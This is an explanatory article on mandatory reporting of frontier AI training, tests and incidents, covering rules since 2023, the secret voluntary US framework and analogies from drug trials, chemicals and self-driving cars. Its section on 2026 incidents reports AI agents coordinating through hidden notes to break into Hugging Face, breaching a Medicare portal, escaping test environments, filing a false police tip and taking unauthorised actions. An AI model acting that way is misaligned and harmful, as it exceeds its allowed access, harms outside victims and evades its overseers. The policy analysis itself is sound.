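# Mandatory safety test reporting for frontier AI developers and cloud providers

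## What a reporting duty covers, and the rules tried since 2023

Mandatory safety test reporting rules require the companies that train the largest AI models to tell a government about the training and their test results. Some versions also cover companies that own the computers or rent them out. The United States government imposed such a duty by executive order in October 2023 and dropped it less than fifteen months later. The European Union and three US states have since enacted reporting duties, and members of Congress have introduced a federal bill.

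Designers of a reporting regime have to decide which party should report what, and how to enforce the duty when a cloud provider cannot see what its customer trains on its computers. A hypothetical case helps with both questions.

### One training run, from plan to release

Harrow, an imaginary AI company, wants to build a new language model but has no computers big enough to train it. It rents a computing cluster from Tarn, an imaginary cloud provider. A cluster is a large set of AI chips on a fast network that lets them all work on one training run. Harrow trains the model from 1 February to the end of April, tests it in May and releases it in June. If Harrow used its own cluster instead, a reporting duty that applied only to cloud providers would not cover the training run.

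A training run is all the computation that produces a model or substantially changes it. It includes initial training on a large body of text, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The run produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that anyone with a copy and enough chips can use to run the model. Lawmakers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, and a frontier developer is a company that trains a model above the threshold of the law in question. The threshold is 10^26 operations in California and 10^25 in the EU, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff.

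Suppose Tarn's cluster has a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second and Harrow achieves 40 percent of that. Its training run passes 10^25 operations on 3 February and 10^26 on 1 March, and reaches about 3 × 10^26 by the end of April. California's law applies to Harrow before 1 March, because it covers developers that have begun training a model that will pass 10^26 operations.

Harrow's first report could be due before its training run starts. In September 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), that would have required developers to report every quarter any large training runs they planned for the following six months. If Harrow had decided on its February start by the previous September, it would have had to include the run in its report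 for the July-to-September quarter.

Tarn's first possible report concerns the hardware. The 2023 executive order (Federal Register, 2023) required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster that met a threshold of 10^20 operations per second to report its existence, location and total computing power. Tarn's cluster just qualifies. On a cluster a third as fast, Harrow would still slightly exceed 10^26 operations by the end of April, so Harrow would have had to report but Tarn would not.

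When Harrow signs the rental contract, Tarn might have to carry out a know-your-customer check, as banks do. This means establishing who a customer is, and sometimes what the service is for, before or while serving them. The 2023 order applied the idea only to foreigners. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity, and to make their foreign resellers verify identities. Tarn would not have had to report Harrow under these rules if Harrow were American.

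From February to April, Harrow could owe information on the run and on how it protects the run from thieves and saboteurs. Tarn knows much less, because Harrow loads its own software and keeps its data private. Tarn sees only the electricity use, the network traffic and the bill. Workload classification means inferring from outside signals like these what kind of job a cluster is running, such as training a model or serving one to users. Attestation offers firmer evidence because the hardware produces a signed statement about what software it ran, and an outsider can check the signature. Even with a perfect workload classifier, Tarn would learn only that Harrow was training something large, not what the model could do.

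Suppose an intruder copies Harrow's half-trained weights in March. Theft of weights and loss of control of a model are both examples of a critical safety incident, a serious event that triggers a separate, fast report. Harrow would have to report the theft within one to fifteen days, depending on the law and the harm. The laws also differ on what counts as an incident. According to Kodama and Chen's summary, the theft is enough in the EU, while California counts unauthorised access to weights only if it leads to death or injury.

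The safety test results come in May. They cover what the developer or an outside tester found when probing the model for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. Much of this work is called red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. The 2023 order required companies like Harrow to report red-team results on four subjects in particular: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

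Harrow's engineers will probably start using the model inside the company as soon as it works, well before June. A reporting duty that begins at release would miss that period. California's duty covers it by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Harrow may have to file another report or publish a document when it releases the model in June, and its duties continue after that. A serious accident in August would require an incident report. A large round of fine-tuning in September would count as training again. Under the 2024 proposal, a company that no longer met the criteria for reporting would still have had to confirm "no change" in seven quarterly reports before it could stop.

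### Reporting, publishing, auditing and asking permission

People on both sides of the debate often confuse four duties, including reporting and publishing. Reporting means sending information to a government body, which may keep it secret. The Commerce Department would have treated everything that companies filed under its 2024 rule as confidential. Publishing means making information available to anyone. California's law requires both. A large developer must post a "frontier AI framework" on its website explaining how it handles catastrophic risk, and must send incident reports and its internal-use summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

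The difference matters most for test results. If Harrow's testers find a line of questioning that gets the model to give usable advice on growing a pathogen, a regulator has good reason to read the finding, which Harrow would reasonably not want to publish. Publishing a safety framework, however, lets researchers, journalists and rivals examine and criticize it, which they cannot do with a confidential filing.

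In an audit, an independent verifier from outside the company examines a developer's tests and safeguards and reports on them, so that the regulator need not rely on Harrow's word. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to bringing in external evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with the model before release. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that California created frameworks that month for certifying AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Such a register makes auditors easier to find and trust, but it does not by itself oblige Harrow to hire one.

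Under a licensing regime, Harrow would need an official's permission to train or release a model. A reporting duty leaves that decision with Harrow. If the May tests go badly, Harrow must tell the government, but it may still release the model in June unless some other law prevents it. A president who wants no licensing can therefore accept reports, at least voluntary ones. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, sets up voluntary arrangements for early government access to models, and the same section rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

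Some proposals go beyond reporting but stop short of requiring permission. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated a draft bill in Congress under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal court to block a model, but only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) noted that safety advocates thought the proposal too weak, and that Anthropic said it would reconsider the risk thresholds. Under the bill, a developer could go ahead unless the government persuaded a judge to block the model.

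### What a regulator can do with a report

Commerce justified its 2024 proposal mainly on defence grounds, because it was relying on a defence statute. Officials wanted to know how many US companies were building such models or had the hardware to do so, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough to go into military equipment. They also wanted to learn of dangerous abilities early, so that the government could invest in countermeasures or ensure that developers had adequate safeguards against theft and misuse. One official, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), described the aim as "a system to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research". A company's first notice would have contained little detail, but Commerce planned to follow it with detailed questions,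 which the company would have had 30 days to answer.

Reports also have uses that don't depend on a defence rationale. A regulator holding Harrow's test results could warn banks and hospitals that a model good at finding software flaws is a month from release. With results from five developers, it could see whether one of them is testing far less than the rest. It could also check developers' reports against those from cloud providers. If Tarn reports a large cluster busy from February to April and no developer reports a training run, the regulator would have reason to ask what the cluster was used for. This kind of check is the main reason for including cloud providers.

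A report can also become evidence. California may fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to report an incident or for breaking the commitments in its own published framework. Governments can demand documents without a reporting law. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents, which were already public. But an agency has to suspect something before it sends a subpoena, while a standing reporting duty gives officials information they don't yet know to request.

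### The rules since October 2023

| Date | Measure | Main content | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | Developers and cluster owners report to Commerce | Revoked |
| 11 September 2024 | US proposed rule | Reports every quarter | Never took effect |
| 20 January 2025 | Revocation of Order 14110 | Ends the order's reporting duties | In effect |
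| August 2025 | EU duties for the largest general-purpose models | Risk assessment, security, incident reports | In force |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 | Published frameworks, incident reports | In force |
| 2 June 2026 | US executive order on advanced AI | Early government access to models | Voluntary |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Audits, risk frameworks, incident reports | Bill only |
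| 29 September 2026 | Accord between the White House and six companies | Internal controls, outside auditors | Voluntary |
| By October 2026 | Illinois's frontier AI law | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reports | Enacted |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's, with faster incident reports | Enacted, starts in January |

The duties that certainly bind a frontier developer in December 2026 are therefore California's and the EU's. The EU's duties apply to any company with a model on the EU market trained with more than 10^25 operations, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver. A company that declines to sign the code of practice, as Meta did, has to show by other means that it complies. Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that the European Commission would begin enforcing these duties in August 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The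 American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state to have enacted frontier AI oversight. The Californian and European duties both fall on developers, so Harrow would have to file reports, but Tarn, which only rents out chips, would not.

Nothing on the list is compulsory at the federal level. The Commerce Department sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024 under the 2023 executive order, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the September 2026 accord as voluntary. The accord commits its signatories to safeguards and audits of their own but imposes no legal duty.

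The bipartisan Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act would change that. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) promises requirements that increase with the developer's size and a single national standard in place of differing state rules. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). That same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The FRONTIER Act was still a proposal at the start of November.

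The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, but they found it unclear what form any federal action would take. A single national standard for reporting catastrophic risk could displace California's SB 53, the only US law on the list that certainly obliges developers to report today.

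## Deciding whether to require reports or ask for them

Harrow will have its test results in May whether or not the law requires them. A government can ask for the results, as the US federal government now does, or require Harrow to report them. Asking is faster and needs no statute. Whether Harrow would provide the same information voluntarily depends on what it stands to lose by answering.

### The case for compulsion

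Most of the evidence exists only inside Harrow. Its staff hold the test logs, know which tests they skipped and can run the model without the safeguards that customers' versions have. An inspector who distrusts a factory's pollution figures can test the river downstream, but nobody outside Harrow can make a similar check before release. Tarn, which owns the chips, knows little more than how much electricity they use.

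Competition gives Harrow a reason to keep quiet. Suppose Harrow and a rival both discover that their models can help a novice break into a hospital's network. If both disclose this, customers have no reason to switch, but if only Harrow does, it loses contracts to a rival whose model is just as dangerous. Each company does better by staying silent, whatever the other does. If a rule requires both to report, neither loses contracts to the other by disclosing the danger.

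The simplest economic models of disclosure predict that no rule is necessary when buyers know that a result exists and can compare it with other firms' results. Buyers treat silence as bad news, so the firm with the best results publishes them, then the second best has to follow, and so on until only the worst firm has anything to hide. But Harrow's customers don't know which tests it ran, and its score on a private test means little beside a rival's score on a different one.

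Governments also need time to prepare, for example by warning hospitals about a model that finds software flaws. The current White House accepts this, and built its voluntary system around early warning. The dispute is over whether asking for that warning is enough to get it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in the voluntary system if major developers decline to take part, if officials define the covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

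### Objections and replies

Reporting costs money, which burdens small companies more than large ones. For a developer of Harrow's size, the cost is minor. Tarn's cluster would hold roughly 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, Harrow's three months of training would cost about $430 million. Employing ten people full-time to prepare reports, at $300,000 each a year, would add less than one percent. Cost is a stronger objection to a low compute threshold, which would cover companies with far smaller budgets. Unwritten rules also burden companies. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found that after a few weeks of such rules, some in the industry longed for Biden-style regulation.

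A second worry is that secrets will leak. The Congressional Research Service points out that sensitive model details gathered in federal systems would attract attackers. Developers already guard such details closely. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over evaluators' publications because they feared for their trade secrets. But a report can leave out the weights, the training data and the exact prompts that defeated a safeguard. The voluntary system involves access to the model itself, which is much more sensitive than a summary of tests, so a company that agrees to give that access has a weak case for withholding the summary. Some summaries would still be dangerous if they leaked, and an agency that can't store them safely shouldn't collect them.

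The tests are also immature, and a statute that names particular ones could keep Harrow's engineers running obsolete tests for years. Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring a developer to report which tests it ran, how it ran them and what it found, without prescribing any. A voluntary system has the same problem, since officials still need some test to decide which models to review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the American system the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and judges models against it, in secret, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes.

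Mandatory reporting gives developers a reason to test less, and letting them choose their own tests makes this worse. If Harrow must report whatever it finds, it can shorten the report by looking for less, and its lawyers may advise it to do so. Requiring a minimum amount of testing would address this but would bring back the risk of locking bad tests into law. A workable compromise is to name the subjects, as the 2023 executive order did with four, leave the methods open, and require developers to state where they did no testing. A regulator could then see, for example, that a developer had done no testing on biological weapons. Developers would still have an incentive to test carelessly, which an independent verifier would have to address.

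Britain's government worries most about losing access to foreign models. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that companies in the United States and China develop the frontier models, and that unilateral British rules could keep those models out of the country. He also said no country could pass such a law alone, according to the headline of Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (2026). On 5 December the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for developers to give independent researchers access to models before commercial release, and likened this to safety assessment in aviation and medicine. She contrasted the £80 million a year that Britain spends on its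 AI Security Institute with more than £2 trillion of annual AI spending worldwide, a ratio of about one to 25,000.

Reynolds has a point about tests that delay a release, because a company could skip a smaller market. It has much less reason to leave if it only has to submit results it already has. Avoiding legislation does not make early access secure either. Britain had passed no law when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to let American officials review new models before the British institute tested them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). Washington had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The British government now hopes for common safeguards through a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency,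 though the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has kept open the option of acting sooner.

### How the voluntary American system works

The central document is Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued on 2 June 2026. It is milder than what officials first drafted. A May *Scoop* from Axios (2026) described a version that asked for access at least 90 days before public release. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, Trump cancelled the signing of a stricter order, and his adviser David Sacks then secured a 30-day window and voluntary terms while others pushed for mandatory ones.

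Under the order, Harrow could ask the government whether its new model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials, using a classified benchmark of the model's ability in cyber operations. If the model qualifies, Harrow may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which Harrow and the government choose together. These partners might include power grid operators or banks that want to find their own weaknesses first. The 30 days count back from the release to partners, not from the public launch. If Harrow planned to give partners access on 1 June, officials could have access as early as 2 May.

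Officials would examine the model, but the order does not call for Harrow to share its own test results, its training plans or news of accidents. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to face probing questions about red-teaming, so some of this information may come out in conversation. The benchmark also measures only cyber ability, so as the order is worded, a model that gave excellent advice on growing pathogens but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

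Agencies had 60 days to turn the order into a working framework. An official confirmed on 3 August that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House presented it to selected companies the next day but has never published the text. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes its contents, drawing on people familiar with the briefing and on other reports. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials asked for models as close to launch as possible. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed access logs and limits on its use by the developer's own staff.

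The last provision could matter a great deal because it would limit internal use before release. The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download, though Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering adding them. The timing also makes the review less useful as a warning, because officials who first see a model near its launch have little time to act on what they find.

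Companies that weren't at the meeting can't know how to volunteer. Even those present had to rely on memory, because the White House didn't let them scan or photograph the document, according to a September *Scoop* from Axios (2026). That month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy favours the largest developers. The signatories included Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, which rarely agree on regulation. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework. The text was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

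Under an older voluntary arrangement, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, access to major new models before and after release. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models since the Biden administration. The agreements left out some frontier developers and did not require anyone to publish test results. CAISI recently announced further agreements, then took the announcement down on instructions while the White House worked on its order, a source told Axios' *AI+ Government*. The order gives no role to CAISI, the civilian office with the most practice at this work.

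The most recent piece is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, signed by the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino describes its four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor then checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems found. None of the four layers includes reporting to the government. If Harrow signed the accord and its auditor found a serious fault, the auditor would report it to Harrow's directors, who might not tell anyone else.

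### Is it licensing in practice?

Several critics from different political camps say the voluntary system is really a licensing regime. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute used the phrase "de facto licensing regime" in a comment that Nolan quotes. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had argued the same in June. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the fullest account.

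Its case rests on a sequence of events. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, adds that Commerce cleared Anthropic on 26 June to release Mythos 5 to a small set of government-approved organisations.

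The order's clause against mandatory licensing limits what officials can set up under its section on frontier models, but it does not stop them from using other powers, such as export controls. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, describes the order as resting on broad executive discretion and seeking to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

Anthropic was under something like a licence in June, because a government order took its models off the market and an official decision allowed one of them to partly return. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and it waited twelve days for approval. It also said that it did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a law firm's note to clients, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues find no penalty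 in the executive order for staying out, but they warn that a company that does so might be at a disadvantage in government contracts or in the choice of trusted partners.

The critics are right about those two companies in those weeks, but they overstate their case when they describe a general system. No rule requires Harrow to apply for anything, and two episodes are weak evidence of how officials would treat an unknown developer. The arrangement is still harsher in one respect than an ordinary licence, which comes with published criteria and usually a way to appeal. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, and asks Congress for mandatory disclosure and judicial review of any such restriction.

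Under the 2026 arrangement, Harrow doesn't have to file any reports, but it may have to wait for a telephone call before it can launch. Compulsory reporting seems mild by comparison, because it leaves the decision to release with Harrow.

### Timing in the 2026 incidents

A series of intrusions by AI agents in 2026 showed how quickly developers tell others about such incidents when no federal law requires them to. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has the longest known history. Nolan reports that OpenAI researchers traced it to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model struggled with their assigned tasks and began leaving one another notes. The notes grew into a message board where agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work. According to Mitchell, OpenAI announced the breach in late July, nearly three months after the first notes.

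The researchers reconstructed this afterwards, so it's possible that no one at OpenAI understood the notes in May. However, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

The delay is clearer in the Australian case. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That is at least nine weeks, counting from the last day of June to the first of September. If OpenAI knew of the breach as soon as it happened, a fifteen-day limit, the longest that Harrow could face for its stolen weights, would have required notice by mid-July at the latest. If OpenAI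 found out only in late August, the same limit would have made almost no difference.

Anthropic's cases raise the same difficulty. Mascellino counts four in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and Anthropic had disclosed intrusions of this kind by the end of July. Neither Mascellino nor Nolan reports when Anthropic discovered them or when it told the owners. A different kind of case, with a known delay, began in July when Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that the police called the two months it took to detect and report this "unacceptable". A deadline running from discovery would not shorten the part of those two months that passed before the false tip was detected.

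At least one voluntary disclosure was quick. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests in July, and it reported this publicly by 6 August. But the institute is a government body that was reporting on its own tests and had no customers to lose.

A deadline would therefore have helped most where a developer knew about an intrusion and delayed disclosing it. The law would also have needed a broad enough definition of an incident. Axios reports that state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face. A definition that required a break-in would still have missed the notes in May, when agents were working around the limits of a test but had not yet got into anyone's systems. An ordinary incident report goes to a regulator, so for Canberra or Hugging Face to get a notice in time to be useful,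 the law would also have to require the developer to tell the victim.

These cases support compulsory incident reports more than compulsory test reports. Developers or their contractors failed to notice or pass on events that had already affected outsiders, but the cases don't show that a regulator who had read the test results would have prevented any of those events.

### Who wants compulsion

The developers have moved further toward mandatory rules than the White House has. OpenAI has called for mandatory federal rules, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews the blueprint for a federal framework that the company published in June. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both calling for outside safety checks while building their own private oversight systems (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario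 Amodei, signed the September accord but told reporters that it was only "a start". These companies have their own reasons to prefer a statute, which would bind their competitors and be harder for an official to change with a phone call.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would go beyond reporting and make testing compulsory. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, wants oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", a direct criticism of the NSA's role. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said after the summer's intrusions that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient", and called for mandatory incident reporting with power to investigate. The Institute for Progress (IFP) also wants Congress to put incident reporting into law, and to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

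Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. But according to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, and the government has already built part of what a law would need. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points to the classified benchmark, which officials could use to tell when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Congress could base a reporting requirement on that benchmark, though it would first have to let developers know where the threshold lies.

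## What reporting duties achieved in other industries

The AI laws are too new to have much of a record, but American regulators have run similar schemes for years, some for decades. Sponsors of clinical trials, chemical makers and developers of automated vehicles have to report on their own work, as Harrow would have to. Pilots may report their own mistakes in confidence. Banks have to report on their customers, so their duty is the nearest model for one on Tarn.

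### Clinical trials: a public deadline without fines

A US law of 2007 requires whoever is responsible for a clinical trial, usually the sponsor that started it, to publish the results even if the drug failed. The sponsor must register the trial on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) explains that the sponsor must then post a summary of the results within 12 months of the primary completion date, when the last data on the main outcome are collected. The duty covers only some trials of products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (2025) lists phase 1 drug trials (the small early ones) and feasibility studies of medical devices among the exemptions.

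Registration makes missing results easy to spot, because anyone can look up a trial that ended two years ago and see whether its results were posted. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, *The Lancet*, 2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report and found that 41 percent had met the deadline and 64 percent had reported at all. Companies complied more often than universities and hospitals. An earlier study of drugs already on the market, *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* (2019), found results for 204 of 300 finished trials, but sponsors had posted only 27 of those in under 12 months.

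Reporting has not obviously improved since. In 2026 the FDA found no results for 29.6 percent of the trials that very probably had to report them. The law firm King & Spalding points out that the agency did not disclose which years it had examined, so the figure can't be compared directly with earlier figures.

The FDA has hardly used its enforcement powers. It first sends a "pre-notice" inviting the sponsor to correct the problem, then a formal notice of noncompliance. A sponsor that does not act within 30 days can be fined, at a rate the trade publication Clinical Trials Arena puts at over $10,000 a day. According to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* (2025), the agency could not issue fines until a 2016 rule filled in the details of the law, which Congress had passed nine years earlier. By April 2026, the agency had sent 232 pre-notices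 since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. Columbia Gorge News reported that none had led to a civil penalty.

The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors that ignored a formal notice (FDA, 2024). The agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. On 30 March 2026, it wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. TranspariMED, which campaigns for publication of trial results, said the FDA had never before contacted most of these institutions about their legal obligations.

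Formal notices seem to get responses. The table in FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* lists response letters for six of the eight, dated three and a half to ten months after the notice. Eight cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that the FDA could have raised compliance a good deal by sending more notices.

### Chemical risks: what DuPont kept to itself

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The section sets no fixed reporting dates, and the company decides whether its information meets that test. Nobody knows what share of companies comply, because the EPA has no list of the studies in their files.

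The best-known failure concerns PFOA, a chemical that DuPont had used since 1951 to make Teflon products near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 DuPont studied pregnant workers and their babies and found the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta. By 1987 it understood that PFOA in local drinking water exceeded the company's own guideline. The EPA learned of both only in March 2001, when Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont, sent it documents he had obtained in the lawsuit. In 1997 the EPA had asked DuPont, under a waste permit, for "known toxicological information" about PFOA, but DuPont left the 1981 data out of its reply (EPA, 2013).

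A general duty to report and a direct question both failed to get the information from DuPont. A court's power to make the company hand over documents worked, and then so did the threat of a penalty. While negotiating with the EPA in the winter of 2004–05, DuPont delivered 41 boxes of papers, in which the agency found three more studies that the company should have reported.

Daily penalties over nearly twenty years for the placenta data alone came to a theoretical $183.8 million, but the EPA did not expect to collect it. DuPont was ready to argue that the data merely confirmed what it had already reported from animals. If a judge had therefore found that DuPont's silence had not directly disrupted the EPA's work, the agency's own policy would have divided the sum by 30, to $6.1 million. A judge could also have counted only the five years before the complaint, which would have cut the maximum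 to $16.6 million, or dismissed the charge as too old. No administrative judge had ever imposed the full daily rate for this offence. On the drinking water charge, DuPont could also cite an EPA amnesty programme from the 1990s. The judge said she had "great difficulty making sense" of its wording.

DuPont settled in December 2005 for $10.25 million, then EPA's largest civil administrative penalty under any environmental statute, and committed another $6.25 million to environmental projects. According to the EPA, the settlement covered eight alleged violations, seven of them under section 8(e). DuPont told the trade magazine ENR that it was settling without admitting liability. The Los Angeles Times article *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* put the maximum possible fine at about $300 million, so DuPont's penalty was about 3 percent of the maximum.

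Harrow's lawyers could reuse DuPont's argument almost unchanged if a law required the company to report only "substantial" new risks. They could say that Harrow's May results on pathogens merely confirmed what testers had already found in last year's models.

### Automated vehicles: crashes without mileage

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has had a standing order since 2021 that requires named companies to report crashes involving two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, is meant to do all the driving within set conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but a human driver has to watch the road throughout.

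The triggers are mostly physical events. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a company to report if the system was in use within 30 seconds of a crash that killed someone, sent anyone to hospital, set off an air bag or struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, a crash also counts if a vehicle has to be towed. These reports are due within five days of the company learning of the crash. Less serious crashes involving automated vehicles go into monthly reports if, for example, the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

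This reporting costs very little. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) names 106 companies under the order and estimates 9,574 reports a year at two hours each, for a total labour cost of about $2.4 million, or roughly $250 a report. It also explains why, in 2025, NHTSA dropped its one-day deadline for reporting the worst crashes. Companies had to keep staff on call at weekends and on holidays, while the agency often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a notable crash, without waiting to file.

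The reports have led to investigations, as intended. In October 2024 NHTSA began examining Tesla's Full Self-Driving driver-assistance system because four reports described crashes in glare, fog or similar conditions. This first phase covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine such crashes and moved to a more detailed engineering analysis. According to the first phase's closing summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla reported a fatal crash of November 2023 on 27 June 2024, and the next day it began developing an update to the part of the software that detects poor visibility. The timing suggests that the report may have prompted the update, though one case can't show that it did.

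The seven-month gap before that report is less reassuring. The deadline runs from when a company learns of a crash, so a long gap does not by itself prove a violation. But NHTSA concluded that weaknesses in Tesla's internal data could have led to under-reporting. In October 2025 it had opened an audit after Tesla submitted many reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). The consumer group Consumer Reports complained that the agency had narrowed its rules for Level 2 systems that year, so that a crash whose only reportable consequence is a tow no longer has to be reported.

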